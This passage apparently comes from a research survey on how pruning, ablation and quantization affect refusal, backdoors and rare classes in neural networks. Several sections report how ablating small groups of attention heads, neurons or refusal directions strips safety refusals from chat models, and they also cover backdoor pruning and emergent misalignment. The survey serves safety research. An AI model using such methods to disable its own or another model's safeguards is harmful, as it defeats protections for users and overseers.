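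Even with these filters, the number of safety neurons depends on a chosen cutoff, because activations on harmful and harmless prompts differ for almost every neuron. Zhao and colleagues ranked the remaining candidates by how well each one separated the two kinds of prompt and kept a fixed number, such as the top 2,500. The share in the table therefore reflects how many they chose to keep. The classifier method's count also depends on its cutoff. Slightly loosening it for Llama-2-7B increased the count from 3,589 neurons to 7,568.

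To compare the two selection methods, Zhao and colleagues held the chosen neurons at their typical values on harmful prompts, which makes a model more likely to refuse. In Llama-3.1-8B, doing this to the 1,000 neurons chosen by their own method reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 33.1% to 1.1%. The model's score on a conversation test fell from 6.60 to 5.22 out of 10, and it refused 8.8% of harmless questions. Using the classifier's 10,811 neurons reduced the jailbreak success rate to 0.1%. But the conversation score fell to 4.08 and the model refused half of the harmless questions, probably because many of the extra neurons served other purposes.

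This experiment shows that the selected neurons can trigger refusals, but not that refusals depend on them. The statistical tests can't show that either, since a neuron may respond to the topic or wording of the harmful prompts. Similarly, Wei and colleagues found that more than half of the attention heads in Llama-2-7B-chat could distinguish harmful from harmless instructions with over 95% accuracy, yet removing the most accurate heads disrupted refusals less than removing the weights found by subtraction, for the same loss in the model's accuracy.

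If safety weights are a fixed part of a model, different harmful prompts should lead researchers to the same ones. Li, Su and colleagues (2026) tested this with ten sets of prompts in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* They measured overlap as the number of components found with all ten sets divided by the number found with at least one. In Llama-2-7B-chat, the overlap for one of the scores that Wei and colleagues used was 0.29, and it fell to 0.18 after excluding weights important for ordinary tasks. For a method that selects whole neurons in the same model, the exclusion reduced the overlap from 0.62 to 0.16. Li and colleagues conclude that current methods don't reliably identify a stable safety region.

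If the ten selections are equally large, an overlap of 0.18 means that between 20% and 69% of the weights in each selection appear in all ten. Random selections of 1% of the weights would have almost none in common. The evidence therefore fits a stable core of weights, plus others that vary with the prompts. *NeST* (2026) reports more overlap among safety neurons identified with classifiers, with an average of 76.8% between runs with different random seeds and over 90% for most models between different sets of harmful prompts. Some of the gap may be because requiring all ten selections to agree is a stricter test.

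### Safety experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, a whole expert could specialize in refusals. In *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026), Marbut, Wheeler and Olson looked for such experts in GPT-OSS 20B, Mixtral 8x7B and OLMoE 1B-7B. They recorded which expert the router ranked first for the last few tokens of 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts. In GPT-OSS and OLMoE, most experts ranked first about equally often for both sets, but a few ranked first much more often for one set than the other. Other researchers call these few "safety experts".

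Marbut and colleagues then tested whether these experts had a special role in refusal. They calculated a refusal direction from each expert's output, subtracted it as the model replied, and measured how often the model answered harmful requests. For comparison, they did the same with randomly chosen experts whose routing differed less between the two kinds of prompt.

The results supported the idea of safety experts only in GPT-OSS. Without a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's message), subtracting a safety expert's direction led to harmful answers 32% of the time on average, compared with 12% for the random experts. The difference remained significant with two system prompts that asked for safe behavior. In OLMoE, the two groups had about the same effect. In Mixtral, their effects were similar without a system prompt, but the random experts had a larger effect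 with a short safety prompt (21% against 4%). These averages come from short replies to only 25 prompts, and an earlier filter had kept only the most promising directions in both groups.

Even in GPT-OSS, the router doesn't concentrate on a few experts. It picks 4 of 32 for each token, and those four receive 15% of the routing probability on average, compared with 12.5% if the probability were split evenly among all 32. Counting only the top-ranked expert therefore exaggerates how specialized the experts are.

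A single expert's output can still contain much of the refusal signal. When Marbut and colleagues searched freely for the best expert, subtracting its direction had on average 78% of the effect of subtracting a direction from a whole layer's output. But all experts in a layer receive the same activations, so the best one may only be passing on a signal that originated earlier. The experiment also didn't switch off any experts, so it doesn't show whether deleting one would end refusals.

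### Backdoors and harmful output

Some rare behaviors, such as backdoors, are worth removing. In *Fine-Pruning* (2018), Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg defended networks that recognize faces, speech and traffic signs against backdoors. They found that triggers activated neurons that were mostly dormant on clean inputs. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't look for these neurons directly, but can rank neurons by average activation on clean inputs and remove the least active first. This tends to remove useless neurons, then backdoor neurons, and finally those needed for ordinary accuracy.

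An attacker who expects pruning can train the backdoor into neurons that ordinary recognition also uses. Liu and colleagues therefore trained the pruned network further on clean data. In some cases, pruning and further training together reduced the backdoor's success rate to 0% with only a 0.4% drop in ordinary accuracy.

Backdoors are good evidence that a network can contain parts that matter little on average but control a rare behavior. They are weaker evidence that refusal works this way, because an attacker planted the connection between those parts and the behavior. A defender who ranks parts by average activation also can't tell a dormant backdoor from a dormant safeguard.

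Recent work on language models often starts with examples of the unwanted behavior. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for weights that help a model write harmful answers after a jailbreak has bypassed its refusals. They scored weights on harmful answers and zeroed the top scorers, except those important for ordinary tasks. Unlike Wei and colleagues' earlier score, theirs kept the sign, so it separated weights that promote harmful answers from those that suppress them.

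Removing only 0.0005–0.001% of the weights greatly reduced harmful answers in three models with 8 billion to 32 billion weights. In the smallest model, that is roughly 40,000 to 80,000 weights. Removing the next-ranked weights, or random weights of similar size, did not have the same effect. Removing weights found using one type of harm, such as malware, also affected other types, such as hate speech. When Orgad and colleagues tried the method on factual knowledge, they couldn't remove the knowledge without damaging other abilities, so the method doesn't simply isolate whatever it targets.

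After pruning, the models refused harmless requests more often, including questions about personal finance. But this caution doesn't fully explain the drop in harmful answers, which also occurred in models that could no longer refuse. Those models often produced incoherent text. They could still recognize harmful requests and explain the risks, and further training on harmful examples largely restored the harmful answers. Pruning therefore disrupted the models' ability to produce harmful text without erasing the knowledge behind it.

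Safety training seems to help create this separation. Orgad and colleagues compared versions of OLMo-3-7B saved at different stages of its training. Harmful output became easier to separate from ordinary abilities as training progressed, especially after the stage that teaches the model to prefer some answers to others. This suggests that training can concentrate a behavior in a small set of weights, even if nobody intends it to.

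*Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (Si, Li and colleagues, 2026) also removed weights associated with harmful answers, but with much larger side effects. Mistral-7B was pruned in steps until at least 3% of its weights were gone. Unsafe replies fell from 22.8% to 1.17%, while over-refusal rose from 22.7% to 46.0% and a general quality score fell from 8.07 to 7.13 out of 10. Pruning 3% evenly across the model in one pass worked far worse, leaving 11.2% of replies unsafe and reducing the quality score to 2.70. The choice of weights clearly mattered, but the doubling of over-refusal suggests that much of the improvement came from a general shift toward refusing.

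The two studies' shares differ by a factor of at least 3,000. Si and colleagues scored weights by their size and inputs rather than by their effect on the loss, and set the 3% stopping point in advance. Neither share measures the size of a "harm module". Orgad and colleagues say their weights are necessary for harmful answers but not sufficient, because a model with only those weights would not work.

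Orgad and colleagues also studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as risky financial advice, can make the model behave badly on unrelated topics. Removing a small set of weights before that training reduced the wider misbehavior, although the model still learned the narrow behavior. Removing random weights or the weights behind harmful answers did not have this effect.

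### Training refusal to survive removal

Training may also be able to spread a behavior out rather than concentrate it. Coalson and Hong call current chat models "fail-open" because disabling one refusal direction is enough to make them comply with harmful requests. Their "fail-closed" training is meant to give a model several independent ways to refuse. In each round, they find a refusal direction, block it along with all those found earlier, and train the model to refuse harmful requests without them. They also train it to keep its original answers to harmless requests.

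After ten rounds of training, erasing all ten directions from Llama-3-8B at once raised harmful compliance only from 0% to 1%. In a version trained with only the latest direction blocked each time, the same test raised compliance to 97%. That version had also learned several directions that could trigger refusals, but they didn't work independently of one another. The first model's last five directions were barely active on harmful prompts, so it may also have learned forms of refusal that a single direction doesn't capture.

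The training also made refusal harder to remove by zeroing weights. In three of the four pairs, the original model reached 85% compliance with harmful requests after losing less than 8% of its ordinary accuracy, while the retrained models generally lost about 19% before reaching that rate. Retrained Llama-3-8B complied with only 78% of harmful requests after losing nearly 25% of its accuracy. Refusal had apparently become more redundant, or more dependent on weights that ordinary tasks also use.

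This protection had little effect on ordinary accuracy in the intact models, but some of them refused more harmless requests. On 50 harmless prompts from XSTest, compliance fell from 98% to 92% in Llama-3-8B and from 100% to 76% in Gemma-2-9B, but rose from 94% to 96% in Qwen2.5-14B.

A model like this should be safer to compress, because a method that preserves ordinary accuracy would have to preserve more of what refusal depends on. Removing selected weights does not test compression, however. The results do show that training affects how easily refusal can be separated from ordinary abilities, so an estimate from Llama 2 may not apply to a model trained differently.

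## Tracing experiments: attention heads that start a refusal

Removing a part of a network shows how much the output changes, but not how the part contributed. An attention head might directly make "I cannot" a more likely continuation, or it might pick up something in the prompt and pass it to later heads that make the refusal more likely. Tracing experiments try to tell these two roles apart.

### Three ways to trace a head

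In a transformer, every layer adds its output to a running total, which the model finally converts into a score, called a logit, for each possible next token. A higher logit means a higher probability. Direct logit attribution converts one head's output on its own to measure how much that head added to each logit. If a head adds 0.8 to the logit of "Sorry" and 0.2 to the logit of "The", it contributes 0.6 toward refusing. A single run of the model gives this figure for every head.

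The method misses indirect effects. Suppose head A adds nothing to either word, but its output causes head B, several layers later, to add 2 toward refusing. Attribution assigns 0 to A and 2 to B, although B would have added nothing without A.

Activation interchange can detect A. The researcher runs two matched prompts, one that tends to trigger a refusal and one that doesn't, and swaps a single head's activations between the runs. In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank (2026) paired "What happened at Tiananmen Square in 1989?" with the same question about the Berlin Wall, and measured the model's loss on its own Berlin Wall answer after each question. The loss is higher when the answer is less likely. The swaps measure the head's "necessity" and "sufficiency", both in a much weaker sense than usual. Suppose the answer has an average loss of 1.0 nats per token after the Berlin Wall question and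 3.0 after the Tiananmen one, a gap of 2.0. If swapping in the head's Berlin Wall activations reduces the 3.0 to 2.9, its necessity is 0.1, or 5% of the gap. If swapping in its Tiananmen activations raises the 1.0 to 1.04, its sufficiency is 0.04, or 2% of the gap.

This gap reflects the subject of the question as well as refusal. Even a model that never refused anything would be unlikely to give an answer about the Berlin Wall after a question about Tiananmen Square, so a head that only carries the subject of the question could also score above zero.

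Knockout is zero ablation, but the researcher measures its effect on later heads rather than on the model's answers. In the example above, knocking out A would reduce B's contribution from 2 to 0. This shows that B depends on A, but it doesn't show what A passes on. None of the three methods measures how often the model refuses, so a researcher still has to let the model write replies and label which ones are refusals.

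### The gate head in Qwen3-8B

Frank first used attribution to rank all 1,152 heads in Qwen3-8B. The top head was in layer 35, near the end of the network. Head 17 in layer 17 ranked 149th on 24 pairs of prompts and 292nd on 120 pairs, and it supplied less than 1% of the direct push toward refusal.

Next, Frank weakened the direction in each head's output that separates sensitive prompts from their matched controls. A head in layer 22 had the largest effect, closing 8.8% of the gap, while head 17 came sixth with 1.8%. Frank then ran the interchange test on the ten highest-ranked heads, and head 17 had the strongest combination of necessity and sufficiency. Both effects were tiny, at about 1.1% and 0.3% of the gap, but they are unlikely to be noise. Frank randomly flipped the signs of the measurements 10,000 times and never got a combined score as high.

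Knocking out head 17 reduced the contributions of five of the six later heads tested. In a smaller check on 20 pairs, the average reduction was 10.5%, compared with 3.9% for ten random heads at similar depths. Frank calls head 17 a gate, an early head that helps start a chain of activity, and calls the later heads amplifiers. The gate comes just after layers 15 and 16, where the signal that a prompt is sensitive forms. It attends to the sensitive word, while the amplifiers attend mostly to formatting and position.

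Frank repeated the analysis on two smaller chat models, Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B:

| Model | Gate | Necessity | Sufficiency | Later heads weakened by knockout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Layer 17, head 17 | 1.13% | 0.34% | 5 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | Layer 13, head 7 | 3.37% | 3.31% | 3 of 5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Layer 13, head 2 | 8.45% | 1.34% | 2 of 3 |

In Phi and Gemma, the gate also had the largest effect in the second step, so it was easier to find there than in Qwen.

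The Qwen result illustrates how a low attribution can hide an upstream cause. It is weaker evidence about refusal, because an automated count found only 9 refusals among Qwen's replies to the 120 political questions, 8 of them about Tiananmen Square. The interchange test also covered only ten heads, so there could be other gates. Blocks of neurons supplied about 23% of the direct push, but Frank didn't trace which neurons were responsible.

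### Effects on written replies

Ablating the gate did not make Phi comply, which suggests that the gate does not control refusal by itself. An automated check counted 30 refusals out of 30 both before and after Frank ablated the gate. Ablating 26 heads spread over several layers reduced the count to 18. In Gemma, ablating whole groups of candidate heads only reduced the count from 30 to 29.

Frank then ran a larger test on Phi, in which people who didn't know which heads had changed labeled 33 replies for each condition:

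| Heads ablated in Phi-4-mini | Refusals out of 33 |
|---|---|
| None | 33 |
| The gate | 32 |
| Five heads in layer 13 | 30 |
| Seven heads in layer 16 | 30 |
| Top ten heads across layers | 8 |
| The earlier group of 26 heads | 14 |

The sample is too small to rule out a modest effect of the gate, since the 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of 15 percentage points to a rise of 8. The difference between the last two groups could also be due to chance. But both reduced refusals far more than the gate did, so refusal in Phi clearly depends on heads in several layers. The test didn't include random groups of ten or 26 heads, or measure ordinary ability, so it can't show that these heads matter specifically for refusal.

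Another experiment suggests that the gate can start a refusal, even though refusals rarely depend on it. Frank rewrote harmful requests in a letter-substitution cipher and taught Phi the cipher with examples in the prompt. An automated check found no refusals in 120 replies. Copying in the gate's activation from the uncoded version of each request raised the number to 58. The same procedure produced no refusals in Qwen, even with ten heads. Nobody checked these counts by hand.

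In other tasks too, locating a computation inside a model doesn't guarantee that intervening there will control the output. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) studied models that write a wrong plus or minus sign partway through a calculation. The sign was determined in similar late layers in five models, but subtracting one direction there flipped the sign in 4% to 93% of the errors, depending on the model and task. The intervention had almost no effect in Phi-4, which builds up the sign across about 15 layers.

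### Single safety heads and groups of heads

Earlier work had reported a much larger effect from a single head. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, looked for the head whose ablation most changed a model's response to each harmful request. Ablating that head in Llama-2-7B-chat raised the share of harmful replies from 4% to 64%. In Vicuna-7B, a chat model built on the same base, it rose from 27% to 55%. Scores on five ordinary tasks changed little.

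The size of the effect depends on the ablation method. Zhou and colleagues either flattened a head's attention, so that its output averaged equally over all the tokens it reads, or shrank its output to almost nothing. When they chose one head for a whole set of prompts, flattening its attention raised harmful replies by about 60 percentage points, while shrinking its output changed them by about 1 point. The two methods selected largely different heads, so these results don't compare the methods on the same head. When they chose heads separately for each request, shrinking the output of three heads could raise harmful replies by 32 to 41 points.

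Zhou and colleagues conclude that safety heads extract important information from the prompt, and that redundancy can hide their importance when a researcher shrinks their outputs. A head with flattened attention may instead send misleading information to later layers, in which case it can break refusal even though the model would still refuse without it. This matters for compression because pruning a head removes its output, whereas rounding its weights leaves it running with slightly distorted attention.

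Studies that remove heads' outputs usually need to remove larger groups of heads. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, ranked heads by how strongly they write along the refusal direction. With 50 of its 1,024 heads ablated, Llama-3-8B gave detailed instructions for a request it had refused. Removing more heads didn't always produce more harmful replies. With 200 ablated, Qwen-7B answered 46% of requests by saying it wasn't sure what the user meant.

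Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSeek*, instead trained a set of on/off switches to find parts that matter as a group. Removing 3.03% of heads and 0.79% of neurons raised harmful replies from 0.8% to 96.9%, while the model kept 92.1% of its general ability. In a model with 1,024 heads, 3.03% is 31 heads. This is strong evidence that refusal depends on this group, but the loss of general ability means the model also uses the group for other tasks.

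### Heads that suppress refusal

Some heads suppress refusals instead. In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff* (2025), Yin, Leong and colleagues studied reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. They trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's activations whether the model would refuse. In poorly aligned models, the predicted chance of refusal stayed high through most of the thinking, then dropped sharply over the last few tokens before the answer.

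To find the cause, the researchers passed each head's output separately through the classifier. This resembles direct logit attribution, but uses a learned refusal score instead of a word's logit. A small number of heads pushed the score down. Ablating the top 3% reduced harmful replies to below 10%. Before ablation, two of the models gave harmful replies to about 32% of requests in a standard test set. The method can miss heads that act indirectly, for the same reason attribution missed the gate in Qwen. Yin and colleagues also warn that ablation could disturb other abilities and that later parts of the model might compensate for the missing heads.

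In *When Thinking Backfires*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) found attention heads in Qwen3-4B that seem to support refusal. When a user turns thinking off, the prompt contains an empty space where the thinking would go, and these heads attend to that space. Ablating them lowered an internal refusal score more than ablating random heads did.

Compression could therefore raise or lower the refusal rate, depending on which heads it damages most. If it damages both kinds, the effects could offset each other, leaving the overall rate unchanged even though the model refuses some prompts it used to answer and answers some it used to refuse.

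### How self-repair hides a part's importance

Self-repair means that later parts of a network compensate when a researcher ablates an earlier one. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) described it at the level of whole layers, finding that another attention layer could make up for one that was missing. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured it for individual heads by comparing attribution with ablation:

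self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct contribution

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Ablation makes this head look less than half as important as attribution does.

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in many later heads across several model families on ordinary text. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes the model predicted the correct token better with a head removed.

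Part of the effect comes from rescaling. Before computing the logits, the model divides its running total by a measure of the total's size. Removing a head tends to make the total smaller, so the division leaves every other contribution larger. By a rough estimate, this makes up for about 30% of a head's direct contribution.

Cancellation can also make the effect of ablating a head small. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, for a net effect of 0.3. Ablating the head also ends the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The logit falls by the same amount if a backup head adds nothing until the first head is gone and then adds 0.7. But if a compression method removes both parts, the logit falls by 0.3 in the cancellation case and by 1 in the backup case.

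*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied a well-known case of backup attention heads in GPT-2 small, an early language model. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model favors "Mary" over "John" by 2.57 logits. Removing the three heads mainly responsible changes this lead by only 0.28, because eight others compensate. Removing all eleven does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

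Gong and colleagues also prove that a completely dormant backup can look identical to a useless part in any measurement of single parts in the intact model. They therefore remove the main heads first, then look for heads whose ablation now matters more. This method ranked a true backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score from the intact model, but it requires the researcher to know the main heads already.

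*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that apparent repair comes from parts that were already opposing the ablated one. The researchers gradually weakened a signal that four chat models use to judge whether statements are true. Of 81 later neurons and directions that the signal could reach, 68 responded in proportion, and 52 of those opposed it. This fits cancellation better than a backup part that suddenly switches on. The extra damage in GPT-2 still points to parts that can substitute for one another. Both findings can be true, because some of the opposing parts began to support the correct answer once the signal had changed enough.

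None of these self-repair studies measured refusal, but Frank's knockout results contain a hint of self-repair. In each model, one of the later heads tested contributed more toward refusal after the gate was removed. This could be partial compensation, which might help explain why Phi kept refusing without its gate. Phi might also have kept refusing because many heads each contribute a little. Ablating the gate and the strengthened head together would help decide between these explanations. If the head is a backup, ablating both should reduce refusal by more than the sum of the reductions from ablating each alone.

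## Repeated training: rare classes and minority groups after compression

Researchers choose which part to change in removal and tracing experiments, whereas ordinary compression changes millions of weights at once without regard to any rare behavior. To find out whether compression harms rare cases most, researchers can compress a network and compare how much its performance drops across classes or groups of people. Much of the early evidence comes from image classifiers, which require little enough compute to train dozens of times.

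### Why a single comparison can mislead

A network starts with random weights and is trained on images in a random order, so two networks trained by the same recipe make different mistakes. Their overall accuracies are usually very close, because the differences average out over the whole test set. Accuracy for a single class varies much more. ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, has only 50 test images per class, so each additional mistake lowers a class's accuracy by two percentage points.

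Suppose accuracy for one class has a standard deviation of 3 points between training runs. The difference between one pruned and one unpruned network then has a standard deviation of 3 × √2, or about 4.2 points, so a 4-point fall could easily be due to chance. With 30 networks of each kind, the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of 3 × √(2/30), or about 0.8 points, so chance would almost never produce a 4-point fall.

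### Uneven losses across ImageNet classes

Hooker, Courville and colleagues introduced this design to the study of compression in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019). They trained 30 networks for each setting. For pruning, they gradually removed the smallest weights during training, which let the remaining weights adapt. They quantized networks after training, with no further adjustment.

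For every class, they subtracted each network's overall accuracy from its accuracy on that class, so a class that fell by 4 points in a network that also fell by 4 points overall counted as unchanged. They then compared the values from the compressed and uncompressed networks with Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to have different spreads, and counted a class as shifted if the p-value was 0.05 or less.

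| Compression | ImageNet accuracy | Classes that shifted | Images whose usual label changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | – | – |
| 30% pruned | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% pruned | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% pruned | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% pruned | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |
| 16-bit | 76.65% | 58 | 2,019 |
| 8-bit, dynamic range | 76.10% | 144 | 2,193 |
| 8-bit, fixed-point | 76.46% | 119 | 2,093 |

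At a 5% threshold, 1,000 tests would flag about 50 classes even if compression affected every class equally, and Hooker and colleagues describe no correction for this. The 58 classes flagged for 16-bit weights and the 68 for 30% pruning are therefore weak evidence of uneven damage, but chance can't explain the 637.

A developer would notice the 4-point drop in accuracy at 90% pruning without testing individual classes. The 50% pruning result is more worrying in practice, because accuracy fell by only 0.8 points while 170 classes shifted. Fixed-point quantization lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points and shifted 119 classes.

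Some shifted classes gained relative to the average, although the losses were larger than the gains. The results don't show that rare classes suffer most, since ImageNet's classes have roughly similar numbers of training images. On CIFAR-10, an easier dataset with ten classes, pruning shifted between zero and two classes, depending on how many weights it removed.

### Pruning Identified Exemplars

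Hooker and colleagues also looked for the individual images that pruning affects. For each image, they compared the most common label from the 30 unpruned networks with the most common label from the 30 pruned ones. If the two labels differ, the image is a Pruning Identified Exemplar (PIE), whether or not either label is correct. For example, if 18 of the unpruned networks label a photograph "cradle" but 17 of the pruned ones label it "bassinet", the photograph is a PIE.

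At 90% pruning, about 10% of ImageNet's test images were PIEs. Even unpruned networks classified only about 40% of them correctly, compared with 77% of all test images.

Some PIEs probably have little to do with compression. Storing weights in 16 bits reduced accuracy by only 0.03 points, yet it produced 2,019 PIEs, more than pruning 30% of the weights did. Perhaps networks are so evenly split on a couple of thousand ImageNet photographs that the majority label can differ between any two groups of 30 networks. Comparing two groups of uncompressed networks would show how many images change label without compression.

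Hooker and colleagues asked 85 people to describe 1,230 images, half of them PIEs, without saying which were which. Participants found PIEs mislabeled or ambiguous more often than other images, which complicates the idea that pruning makes networks forget rare examples. They judged the official label wrong or inadequate for 20% of PIEs, compared with 9% of other images. They found several objects in 59% of PIEs, against 40% of the others, so more than one label could be reasonable. 44% of PIEs required a choice between very similar classes, such as two kinds of crab, against 9% of other images. Abstract depictions, such as cartoons and sculptures, were only slightly more common among PIEs (6% against 3%).

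The PIE count includes harmless label changes as well as real losses. A network that switches from "canoe" to "paddle" on a photograph showing both has not lost any skill, while a changed label on an unusual but clear photograph would be a real loss. D'souza, Nussbaum and colleagues (2021), in *A Tale Of Two Long Tails*, suggest a way to separate the two. They built training sets in which 20% of the images were atypical and another 20% were deliberately mislabeled. After ordinary training, the network had similarly low confidence on both kinds. When they added flipped and cropped versions of the images that the network found hardest, its confidence rose for the atypical images and stayed low for most of the mislabeled ones. A similar test on PIEs could estimate how many are learnable.

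Hooker and colleagues' tests on degraded photographs give better evidence of real loss, because degrading a photograph doesn't change its correct label. Pruning 90% of the weights reduced accuracy from 42% to 25% on images with random specks of noise, but only from 69% to 64% on images with altered brightness.

### Hair color, sex and age

Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020), in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, applied the method to groups of people. They trained networks to recognize blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with labels for sex, age and appearance. Blond women make up 14% of the training images and blond men only 0.85%. Pruning 95% of the weights reduced overall accuracy from 94.7% to 93.4%. The error rates below are averages over ten networks:

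| Type of error | Men | Women | Younger people | Older people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All errors | 2.37% → 2.95% | 7.15% → 8.92% | 5.17% → 6.23% | 5.73% → 7.78% |
| Called blond but not blond | 0.93% → 1.39% | 4.12% → 4.39% | 2.59% → 2.67% | 3.18% → 4.32% |
| Blond but missed | 62.65% → 67.92% | 19.09% → 26.78% | 21.35% → 28.57% | 24.47% → 33.13% |

Hooker and colleagues emphasize that false positives rose by 49.5% for men and 6.3% for women. The rate for men started very low, so its increase was less than half a percentage point. Total errors rose by about a quarter for both sexes.

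Blond men are the rarest group in this task, and whether pruning harmed them more than blond women depends on the measure. Pruning raised the miss rate by 5.3 percentage points for blond men and 7.7 for blond women. But the unpruned networks recognized only 37% of blond men, so blond men lost a larger share of their correct detections, about 14% compared with about 10% for blond women. Most of the disadvantage for blond men existed before pruning.

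The age results are more consistent. Older people are the smaller group, and all three of their error rates rose more than younger people's, both in percentage points and relative to the original rate.

### When bias appears as pruning increases

Hooker and colleagues reported unequal effects at every pruning level they tried, starting at 30%. In *Bias in Pruned Vision Models*, Iofinova, Peste and Alistarh (2023) found that networks could lose far more of their weights before bias grew. They used the same collection and type of network, but usually trained each network to predict all 40 labels together. They trained five networks for each setting and pruned between 80% and 99.5% of the weights.

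Their main measure, bias amplification, shows how far a network exaggerates an association in the data:

bias amplification = group's share of predicted cases − group's share of true cases

If women are 80% of the people with wavy hair but 85% of the people the network labels as having wavy hair, the bias amplification is 0.05. The highest value in the unpruned networks was about 0.05.

Bias amplification rose slightly between 90% and 95% pruning and more clearly beyond 95%. Average accuracy did not reflect this change. It was 90.4% before pruning and 91.1% at 99.5% pruning. In a smaller type of network, the same trends began at somewhat lower pruning levels.

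Iofinova and colleagues attribute their better accuracy to the pruning method and longer training. They removed the smallest weights across the whole network, so a layer with few to spare could keep more of its weights, whereas the earlier studies removed the same share from every layer. The two groups also measured different things, so their results conflict less than they seem to. A network can make more mistakes about both men and women without exaggerating the link between sex and hair.

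Bias also depended on how many labels a network learned. When Iofinova and colleagues trained networks to predict a single label, bias was high before pruning and hardly changed afterward. For the label "oval face", bias amplification by sex was 0.15 in the single-label networks and 0.04 in those trained on all 40 labels. Someone who measured only pruned networks could easily mistake the higher figure for an effect of compression.

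Two further results suggest that much of the added bias comes from close decisions. The images whose usual label changed were mostly ones that the unpruned network had classified with low confidence. When the researchers adjusted the cutoff for each label so that the network predicted it about as often as it really occurred, bias almost disappeared at pruning levels up to 90%. This correction used no information about sex or age and did not change the weights, so the pruned networks must still have contained most of the information they needed.

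### Rare diseases in medical images

Medical image collections allow a more direct test of rarity, because some diseases have hundreds of times more examples than others. *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability* (Khalid, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) used two of these collections. One contains chest X-rays with 20 labels. The most common label, "no finding", has 44,625 training images, and the rarest, air in the center of the chest, has 88. The other collection covers eight kinds of skin lesion, with 203 to 10,944 training images each.

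They pruned two types of network in four ways: by weight size, with SNIP, with a related gradient-based score called GraSP, and at random. They raised the share of pruned weights in steps of five percentage points up to 95% and repeated each setting with three random seeds. For each class, they measured average precision, which is high when the network ranks images that show the disease above those that don't.

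Rarer classes generally lost 20% of their average precision at lower pruning levels than common classes did. They also tended to lose more in total with 95% of the weights removed. Both patterns appeared with all four methods, although some individual classes were exceptions. Khalid and colleagues call this long-tail forgetting, a term Holste and colleagues introduced in an earlier study of chest X-rays.

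The choice of measure could exaggerate the pattern. A network that guesses at random has an average precision roughly equal to the share of test images in the class, which is 38% for "no finding" but about 0.3% for the rarest label in the X-ray test set. If pruning destroyed all of a network's skill, a common class might fall from 70% to 38% and lose less than half its score, while a rare class might fall from 20% to 0.3% and lose nearly all of it. This baseline effect matters mainly for the most common classes. Rare classes also have few test images (only 55 for the rarest label), so their scores are noisier and more likely to cross a 20% threshold by chance. The trend across two collections and four methods still makes a real effect likely, but its size is uncertain.

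SNIP preserved performance best overall and random pruning did worst, but differences in training could account for much of the gap. Khalid and colleagues trained the networks after pruning them with SNIP or GraSP, but not after pruning them by weight size or at random, so the results don't show that SNIP chooses better weights.

They suggest that common diseases develop many redundant features during training, while rare ones depend on fewer. This would make the rare classes easier to damage, but they didn't test this explanation by removing particular features. Their results also fit the theory that rare groups have larger gradients, which doesn't require special features.

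### Lost accuracy and changed stereotypes in language models

Most researchers can't afford to train 30 chat models for each setting, so they usually compress a few existing ones. They also tend to measure how much a model relies on stereotypes rather than its accuracy for each group.

The WinoBias test can measure both accuracy gaps between genders and reliance on stereotypes. The model must identify whom a pronoun refers to in sentences such as "The carpenter apologized to the receptionist because she had broken the lamp". The answer is the carpenter, which goes against a stereotype about carpenters. With "he" in place of "she", the same answer fits the stereotype. Researchers can measure the first by comparing accuracy on male and female pronouns, and the second by comparing accuracy on sentences that fit a stereotype and sentences that contradict one. Female pronouns occur in both kinds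 of sentence, so a model could rely more on stereotypes while its accuracy for men and women stayed equal.

In *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2025) tested four models with seven quantization settings each. The gap in accuracy between male and female pronouns generally changed by less than 3 points. Accuracy tended to fall more on sentences that contradict stereotypes than on sentences that fit them, which widened the gap between the two.

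Exam scores did not reliably reveal such changes. AWQ at 4 bits raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on MMLU, a broad exam, from 63.1% to 64.8%, but its bias score on BBQ questions with too little information to answer also rose, from 3.8 to 7.0, where zero means no lean toward stereotypes. The same setting reduced Qwen2.5-14B's bias score from 2.2 to 1.6. A harsher setting that also rounds the activations cut Llama's exam score to 47.5% and its bias score to 2.3, so a larger drop in exam score doesn't always come with more measured bias.

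The type of measurement also matters. When Marcuzzi and colleagues compared the probabilities that models gave to stereotyped and opposite sentences, quantization often seemed to reduce bias. This was because the models had become less confident about both kinds of sentence, which moved the score closer to neutral. The quantized models also wrote less toxic text. Each result comes from a single run, and the researchers didn't investigate what changed inside the models.

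### Losing the ability to answer "unknown"

BBQ's unanswerable questions show in more detail how a model's answers change. For example, a model might read that a young person and an old person were trying to use an app, then be asked who found it difficult. It can choose the stereotyped person, the other person or "unknown", which is the correct answer.

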